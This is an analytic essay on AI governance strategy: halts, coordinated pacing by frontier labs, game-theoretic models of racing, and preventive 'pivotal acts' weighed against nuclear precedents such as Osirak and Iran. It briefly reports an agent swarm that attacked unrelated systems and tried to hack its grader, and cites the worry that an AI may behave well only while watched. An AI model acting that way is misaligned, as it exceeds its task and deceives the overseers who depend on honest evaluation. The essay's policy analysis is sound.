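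Governments could reduce the overhang by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. MIRI's plan would control chips and algorithms as well, so less of both would accumulate. Bostrom also fears that a sudden restart would expose people to very powerful AI before they had learned to live with weaker systems. In his extreme case, a halt lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous systems, and it can no longer be enforced.

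### The danger of waiting

A halt also leaves criminals with the models they already have while companies wait for better tools to repair software or detect new diseases. The exemption for narrow AI would help medicine but might not help computer security, because the best agent for finding software flaws may be a general model that is good at programming. If the halt applies only to frontier models, open models can catch up, and defenders lose the head start they would otherwise have had.

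Such a delay matters more if the present is already dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of risk to human survival. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up the longer humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A halt can lower the transition risk by giving researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk.

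In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that the state risk should worry people who want to slow technology down. In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If *X* is the sum of these risks over all future time, the probability of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*). Permanent stagnation holds the yearly risk constant at a level above zero, so *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain. They imagine returning the world to 1924. The risk might be lower that year than now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if it did so often enough, one would eventually end in catastrophe.

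Faster progress gets the world through each dangerous level sooner. It also makes people richer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to sacrifice more for safety, so risk rises at first and later falls. In a numerical example where the yearly risk is about 0.1% and slowly increasing, jumping ahead by a decade of progress raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% by only about 0.7 percentage points. In a 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

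Their argument concerns speeding up all technology evenly, so it applies less to halting AI than it might seem to, because a halt on AI would leave vaccines and air filters free to improve. They also show that when risk comes from developing new technologies, a complete stop is always the safest path, while the effect of slowing down is unclear. In a discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

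The comparison for a temporary halt is simple, at least roughly. It improves the odds of survival if

yearly risk during the halt × years < fall in transition risk

Suppose that superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that a year's safety work always removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. After ten years the transition risk is 7%. The fall of 13 percentage points is worth a yearly risk of up to about 1.3%, or 1.5% if the risks are compounded. Assuming that a successful transition ends the yearly risk, the results are:

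| Yearly risk while waiting | Survival with no halt | Survival with a ten-year halt | Best length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 92% | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 80% | 88% | 14 years |
| 1% | 80% | 84% | 8 years |
| 2% | 80% | 76% | 2 years |

Someone who chose a ten-year halt because they thought the yearly risk was 0.5% would lower the chance of survival if that risk was really 2%. The speed of safety work matters just as much. If each year of work removed only 1% of the remaining risk, ten years would reduce a 20% risk to about 18%, and even a yearly risk of 0.5% would outweigh that reduction.

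*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same kind of trade-off and concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. In the 0.5% row, it is best to stop waiting when the transition risk has fallen to about 4.5%, which agrees with that estimate.

### Whose survival

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers waiting much more harmful, because he counts the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. If people have 40 more years to live on average, and success would give them 1,400, launching immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

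In most of his scenarios, a short delay is worthwhile. In the example above, the initial risk is 20% and a tenth of it is removed each year. If the risk of waiting is a typical person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. For someone concerned only with humanity's survival, the best delay was 14 years, at a yearly risk of 0.5%. Both calculations use the same initial danger from AI and the same rate of safety improvement, and differ only in whether the aim is to preserve a typical person's life or humanity as a whole.

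Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves the perspective of future generations for later work. In his simplest model, killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would surely refuse that bargain. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

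The paper's advice about timing, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is useful even to someone who rejects its values. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. A halt years earlier would use up the world's patience while safety research moved more slowly. If nothing bad happened, people might also conclude that the halt had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered.

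### How supporters answer

Supporters of a halt doubt that there is a responsible leader for it to obstruct, because they think the developer described that way is just the most confident one. Barnett and Scher argue that nobody can reliably test whether an advanced AI has acceptable goals, since it might behave well only while people are examining it. Even a sincere, well-funded developer with a large lead may therefore not know whether its system is safe, and outsiders would know even less.

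They can also reply that the lead is too short to be worth protecting. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. At the rate of progress in the example above, six months of safety work would reduce a 20% risk to 19%. The burst of progress Bostrom expects would reduce the risk further, perhaps much further, but only if a developer reaches AGI before stopping, which MIRI thinks is already too dangerous.

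The strongest reply to the charge that a halt helps reckless rivals is that MIRI proposes an international halt, not a halt by one country. If every state stops and inspectors can confirm it, no lagging country can overtake the others. If governments also limit chips and research on algorithms, the overhang is smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord considers both a ban and a treaty between the United States and China possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview. But a halt that partly fails could be worse than no attempt, so the mere possibility of success is weak grounds for trying.

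Full enforcement has its own dangers. Bostrom points out that a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent by accident, because development could not continue anywhere. Each time the date for resuming arrived, officials might prefer to wait a little longer. The inspection system could also help a future government become totalitarian, and MIRI rates the risk of harmful lock-in as medium. It thinks the danger is fairly low if many countries build the system together, and more severe if one country imposes it after winning a race. A halt also leaves in place all the risks of waiting except those from the AI work it has stopped.

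A government that can't tell which strategic situation it is in risks much less by building the ability to halt AI development than by halting it. Registering chips and training inspectors takes years, but the leader doesn't have to give up its lead in the meantime. The government will have paid for some unnecessary inspections if safety research goes well, but it will be able to call a halt if the research goes badly, as long as inspectors can still find the chips.

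## Slowing down from the lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down for a while to make its systems safer without losing first place. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead partly for this reason. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its supporters think the leading companies should prepare to use their lead this way, or start now.

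### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical or legal means to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request resembles the "off switch" that MIRI wants governments to build before they agree on a halt.

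Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to word it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Support was uneven. In one early count, signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff but only about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, and Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing.

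Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was much too mild. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help against a self-improving superintelligence. He thought the time would be valuable mainly if people used it to avoid building such a system.

The AI Futures Project published a far more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, the same month. It describes a scenario, which the group calls Plan A and recommends rather than predicts. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments step in and delay it until 2040. Even with severe limits on AI and robots, change is still very fast by ordinary standards, and the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s.

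### Why now and not in 2023

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should slow down now and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments because some of this would be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

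Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense then. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their faults would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

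Two developments convinced Amodei that the time had come. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which a swarm of agents running on an internal OpenAI model attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking other people's computers. He thought it would be a mistake to blame one careless company, because others, including Anthropic, had had similar but less serious incidents.

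The same policy can therefore be nearly worthless in one year and valuable three years later, even for someone whose values haven't changed. But Amodei's account of 2023 is perhaps too simple. He also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI, and legislators could have used extra time in 2023 even if researchers couldn't. Next year's models will presumably be more informative than this year's, which is always a reason to wait a little longer before slowing down. The case for slowing down now depends on the danger being close, as well as on having models worth studying.

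### How much time a lead can buy

A leader acting alone can't gain much time. Suppose it is three months ahead and drops to half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival draws level after six months. The leader has made three months' worth of progress in that time, so it has gained three months for safety work. If it stops completely, the rival draws level after three months, so the leader again gains three months. However much it slows down, the extra time it gains before losing first place equals its original lead.

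If the lead is only months, this falls far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. This calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that progresses partly by training on the leader's models will also slow down when the leader does, so the lead will last longer.

Once its lead is gone, the more careful company must either speed up again or let someone else set the standard. If takeoff is fast, it may face this choice just as the systems become dangerous. The leader's safety methods will still help if the rival adopts them, but a rival that refused to slow down may not want methods that take extra time. If the leader had kept going, it could at least have used its own methods in the most capable system. That is why Amodei's plan needs the other companies, and eventually China, to slow down too.

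### When rivals would pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the capability frontier, set by the more capable firm, is at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate of disaster per unit of time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

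A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate *e*^(α*A* − β*B*). Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. Both firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show the logic.

If the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, they can pace by both advancing at speed *g*, or they can race. For each unit of current profit, these choices are worth

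both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard. Racing is worth more than pacing when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). The firms then can't sustain mutual pacing, because either could do better by racing.

When the hazard is higher, both firms would rather pace, but each must consider what happens if the other races anyway. A leader that drops to speed *g* loses its lead at the rate 1 − *g*, so a lead of one unit lasts for 1/(1 − *g*) units of time. Staying at the threshold for that long avoids a total hazard of λ/(1 − *g*). The leader also ends up one unit less capable than if it had raced, which subtracts α from the exponent of its profits. Using up the lead against a rival that never slows down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

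These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same parameters and a rising hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9. The leader is at the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. If both firms race, the leader's payoff is 0.345. Suppose instead that the leader paces until its rival draws level. It gets 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival starts pacing too. Slowing down first is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is more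 than about 17% likely to follow.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3, which allowed only racing before, now allows only pacing. This fits Amodei's comparison of 2023 with 2026, since he believes that the danger has grown and that safety researchers can now make better use of their time.

### Hidden progress

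Companies usually have better models in their labs than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh account for this in their theoretical model by assuming that a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival may start racing in response, but the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profits it brings until a disaster occurs.

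At a hazard of 0.8, in the example from the table, pacing lasts only if the delay is less than about 0.35 units of time. That is roughly how long a racing firm would need to double its profits if its rival stood still. If doubling takes six months, each firm must be able to find out within six months what the other is doing. In the first region, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. Pacing can survive any delay in the third region, but any delay makes mutual racing possible too.

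Waiting also has to be short. Suppose two tied firms are already above the threshold and could pause until safety research caught up. At the same hazard of 0.8, they prefer pausing to racing only if the pause lasts less than about 0.1 units of time, which is under two months if profits double in six months. If capabilities are already well ahead of safety, as Amodei fears, self-interest may not be enough to make the companies pause. But the firms in this example are very impatient, and halving their discount rate more than doubles both the longest delay and the longest pause they can tolerate.

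Fudenberg and Koh think Amodei's outside evaluators could help here by revealing progress before a company releases a model. Their treatment of secrecy omits part of the problem, because they assume a hidden model does no harm until its release. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a firm racing in secret could endanger its rival immediately. This is another reason to want evaluators inside companies.

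### A leader nobody can check

The case for letting the leader use its lead to slow down depends on the leader being careful. If it isn't, the extra time does little good, because the company may use it to improve its products or win customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how the company was using the time, since much safety work is private. The Hugging Face attack came from one of the companies that people would have had to trust.

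Mowshowitz favors a rule that depends less on trust. Any company that couldn't meet the required safety standards would have to stop frontier training until it could, whatever its position in the race. The rule would stop a reckless leader while letting a more careful follower continue. But it requires the kind of reliable test that Barnett and Scher think nobody has.

A slowdown can also entrench the leader. If every frontier company has to improve at the same limited rate, their order never changes, and a newcomer with safer methods can't overtake them. If the leader later abandons its promises or falls under the control of a government that wants to misuse its systems, no rival will be strong enough to resist. A reader of *AI 2040* argued that once politicians believed superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the plan assumes, they would probably take over the companies. A slowdown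 meant to give society time to decide would then put the technology under the control of whoever held office.

In a safer world, where safety research would have kept up anyway, a leader that slows down delays AI's benefits and gains very little safety. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each year of slowing down would delay such cures by about a year.

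### Answers from Washington

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and intelligent president. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also thought people were exaggerating the risks, while Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported Amodei. But the government can act against individual models. In June, the White House had used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards.

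David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company from newer rivals. He told companies worried about their unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack could make them liable for huge sums.

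Sacks has a point about permission. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that paces alone loses only about 1.5% of its payoff, even if the rival never follows. But the leader gains only as much time as its lead allows before the rival takes the frontier past the threshold. The point about selfish motives arguably helps the case for pacing, because the firms in the model have only selfish motives and can still sustain a mutual slowdown in the middle region.

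The charge of protecting incumbents is harder to dismiss. Amodei says that coordination would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signatories he knew were sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still support a rule that shuts out competitors. Limiting only the most capable models would answer the charge better, because smaller companies could keep catching up. Pacing also works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the follower runs at full speed until it catches up with the leader.

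Some American politicians were more sympathetic. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules. The lawmakers behind three state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But by mid-September, Congress had no firm plan to regulate frontier AI.

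### A slowdown that looks like containment

Amodei wants to slow down with China and also to stay ahead of it. In his essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In Amodei's view the two goals go together, because a leader can't safely slow down if its rival is about to overtake it.

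China's state-run Global Times dismissed the safety argument as cover for an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together. They also quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

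Chinese officials have their own reasons to describe any American proposal this way. But they could object to the essay even if they read it accurately, since Amodei says openly that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then the two advance together. Amodei instead asks the follower to slow down while it is still behind. A government would agree to that only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than staying behind, and chip controls give it more reason to fear staying behind.

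The proposal could therefore do harm even if nobody carries it out. If Beijing concludes that talk of safety is a way to lock in American superiority, it may speed up work on its own chips and distrust later offers, including better ones. An American government that wanted an agreement could offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, although the chips would help China catch up if it cheated.

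### What companies and governments have done since

The voluntary accord on reviews that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures concern how carefully companies work rather than how fast. Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

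A few days earlier, Trump and Xi had met in Washington. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthrough. Such a channel could help keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't show either country how fast the other's laboratories are moving, and pacing requires that information.

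The companies have made the most progress on evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and was also working with two other evaluators. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of the access Altman had promised.

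Anthropic itself has not slowed down. In November it was developing AI about twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's plan, in which the company promised to accept evaluators on its own but to limit its speed only together with others, though it makes it easier for rivals to dismiss the call for restraint.

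METR's estimate already revealed something a rival would want to know. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it means rivals have to trust METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is going.

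## Acting first against rivals without a decisive advantage

Pacing fails if rivals refuse to slow down, or if nobody can tell whether they have slowed down. A leader in that position might decide to stop them by force while it is still ahead.

### One act to end the race

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known argument for acting first. He expected that two years after one developer could build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others could too. Even if the first developer kept its AI under control, one careless rival would be enough to kill everyone. Building only weak, safe systems wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody else would build a strong one.

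Yudkowsky concluded that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it to prevent anyone else from building an uncontrolled one. He calls this a "pivotal act". *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains that stopping everyone else might normally require a lot of coordination, but an AGI would probably be intelligent enough to manage it. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and meant only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

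Some Americans and Europeans had argued along similar lines about the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that threatening war would make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, but he was willing to fight if it refused. Advocates reasoned that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, and that any war after that would kill far more people. The superpowers later came close to nuclear war more than once, so the Cold War's peaceful end doesn't refute this reasoning.

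But the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. In May 1949 the Harmon Report, a secret study by American officers, assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The officers estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from invading Western Europe.

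Acting first suits a situation with a fast takeoff, an overwhelming lead and rivals that cannot retaliate. A fast takeoff leaves no time to negotiate, and an overwhelming lead lets the leader stop every dangerous project at once. The leader must also be able to keep them stopped, because people will still know how to build such systems afterward.

### How sure the leader has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the act succeeds and *G* the leader's gain from success, compared with waiting. If the act fails, the leader loses *D* even if nobody retaliates, and retaliation costs it a further *R*. Acting is better than waiting when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)(*D* + *R*), which means

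*p* > (*D* + *R*) / (*G* + *D* + *R*)

Suppose that waiting is worth 40, success 90, and failure without retaliation 30. Then *G* is 50 and *D* is 10, and the threshold depends on the cost of retaliation:

| Cost of retaliation (*R*) | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 140 | 75% |
| 440 | 90% |
| 4,940 | 99% |

The largest losses are far larger than the other payoffs because a nuclear war could be many times worse than losing a technology race.

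These thresholds are too low if a rival might retaliate even after the act succeeds, since it could lose all its AI projects and still have its missiles. If the chance of this retaliation is *r*, success is worth *G* − *rR*. When *R* is 440, a 5% chance raises the threshold from 90% to 94%. If the chance is above about 11%, acting is a mistake even when success is certain.

Yudkowsky would object to valuing waiting at 40, because he thinks it almost certainly ends in extinction. Suppose waiting is instead worth −400, while success is still worth 90 and failure with retaliation −410. The leader then has almost nothing to lose, and the chance of success needed to justify acting falls to 2%. Much of the dispute about acting first is therefore about how dangerous it is to wait. A leader who wrongly values waiting at −400 would act with a 10% chance of success. If waiting is really worth 40, that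 lowers the expected payoff by 400.

### What survives a partial success

Suppose the leader faces ten rival projects and has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In the other 40% or so of cases, at least one project survives, and the people running it know that somebody tried to destroy it.

A rival project that survives an attack will probably move its computers somewhere harder to find, stop publishing and expel any outside evaluators. The attack gives its government a new reason to fund it, and the project has more reason to skip safety tests because it expects another attack. The leader now faces a more hostile and less careful rival, and knows less about what that rival is doing. In a slow takeoff, the rival also has years to rebuild.

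After the leader attacks its rivals, even states it left alone would have little reason to accept the inspections that agreements to halt or slow AI development depend on. Inspectors would need a list of each state's data centres, which an attacker could use to choose targets. Fear of attack might also discourage anyone from seeking dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking it by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

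### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

The cost of retaliation depends above all on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that a country could still use after an attack. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat them, but it would have to be extraordinarily thorough. If a rival has 100 launchers and each has a 1% chance of surviving, there is only a 37% chance that none survives:

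| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% |

Launchers' chances of survival aren't independent, since a good sensor may expose many of them at once and a good decoy may protect many. But even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Scholars disagree about whether technology is helping the side trying to find nuclear forces or the side hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. AI could speed this up by searching huge amounts of sensor data. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist replied that AI could also help the hiding side by making deception more convincing. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs*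 essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, doubted that AI would soon let a nuclear power escape retaliation.

Their doubts seem reasonable, partly because of physical limits. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, however intelligent the system analysing the signals. An AI might quickly design a better interceptor, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them. Rivals would probably notice the build-up and could respond with more missiles and decoys, or by preparing to launch at the first warning. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole attack beforehand.

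This is a problem for the pivotal act. Yudkowsky estimates that the leader has about two years before several others can build equally dangerous systems, so it may have to act before it has the hardware to prevent retaliation. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might supply that hardware if they arrived early enough. The leader might also try to stop rival projects without attacking any nuclear forces, but that would leave the rival's missiles intact, and the rival's government might well treat the sabotage of a national AI project as an act of war.

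### Why leaders overrate their advantage

A leader knows its own capabilities much better than those its rivals are hiding. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. An American president who relied on that estimate to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb would have been attacking a nuclear power.

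Bas and Coe show with a formal model that even rational states can make such errors. In the model, one state may be developing nuclear weapons, and another, which can't observe it perfectly, waits to attack until the weapons seem imminent. Progress and detection both depend partly on chance, so the second state sometimes attacks by mistake and is sometimes too late. AI laboratories would be harder to watch in one respect, because a better algorithm can sharply improve a model without any change visible by satellite.

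Suppose five developers could each attempt a pivotal act, the true chance of success is too low to justify one, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one acts. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. The developer that acts is likely to be the one that has most overestimated its chances.

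Fear of retaliation may not prevent the mistake of acting first without a decisive advantage. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, who were willing to accept severe consequences if they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons.

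In the example above, with a retaliation cost of 440, a leader that estimates its chance of success at 95% expects to gain 25 by acting. If the true chance is 60%, acting lowers its expected payoff by 150.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

Nobody has yet attacked a rival's AI projects to prevent superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-designed reactor near Baghdad, because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

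In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the same year, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how it could later use in a better reactor free of inspections, and never meant to produce plutonium for weapons there. After the raid, according to USC Dornsife, Saddam Hussein personally oversaw the secret programme and spared little expense, even though Iraq was fighting a costly war with Iran. He told his scientists to pursue several methods of enriching uranium at once, as the Manhattan Project had done.

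Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no warhead when the Gulf War began in January 1991. An article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the raid delayed Saddam long enough for other events to stop him, and that inspectors then prevented him from ever building a bomb. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

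Israel gained time if Iraq would otherwise have moved quickly from Osirak to a better reactor. But only a war stopped the programme that the raid had provoked, and nobody in 1981 could have counted on Saddam starting one by invading Kuwait nine years later. If he had waited to invade until he had a bomb, historians would probably judge the raid much more harshly.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, and concluded that strikes were more effective than sceptics thought but less effective than advocates claimed.

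Braut-Hegghammer suggests the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. This fits Syria, which lost a suspected reactor to an Israeli raid in 2007 and still has no bomb. A state that already knows how to produce nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and its leaders have more reason to want a deterrent against the next attack. If AI follows the same pattern, an attack would be most likely to backfire against the most advanced rivals, which are the ones leaders worry about most. Chinese laboratories, for example, already have experienced researchers and their own models.

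### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States tested the advanced case in June 2025, when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the war, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, their estimate was nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026). The attackers had therefore gained about six months. President Trump's government said the strikes had "obliterated" the main facilities, but by March 2026 he was citing an imminent nuclear threat to justify a new war, as PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) recounts.

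The second war, which began in February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After two months of fighting, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. According to Reuters, a large further delay might require destroying or removing Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors don't know where it is now.

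Other analysts think the damage went deeper. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, stresses the loss of facilities and key personnel in an assessment described in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Digital Journal reported in April that Spencer Faragasso of the same institute called the setback substantial but said the gains were not permanent. An estimate of the time to a first bomb may well miss some of this damage, since a country that could still assemble one crude weapon might have lost the ability to build an arsenal.

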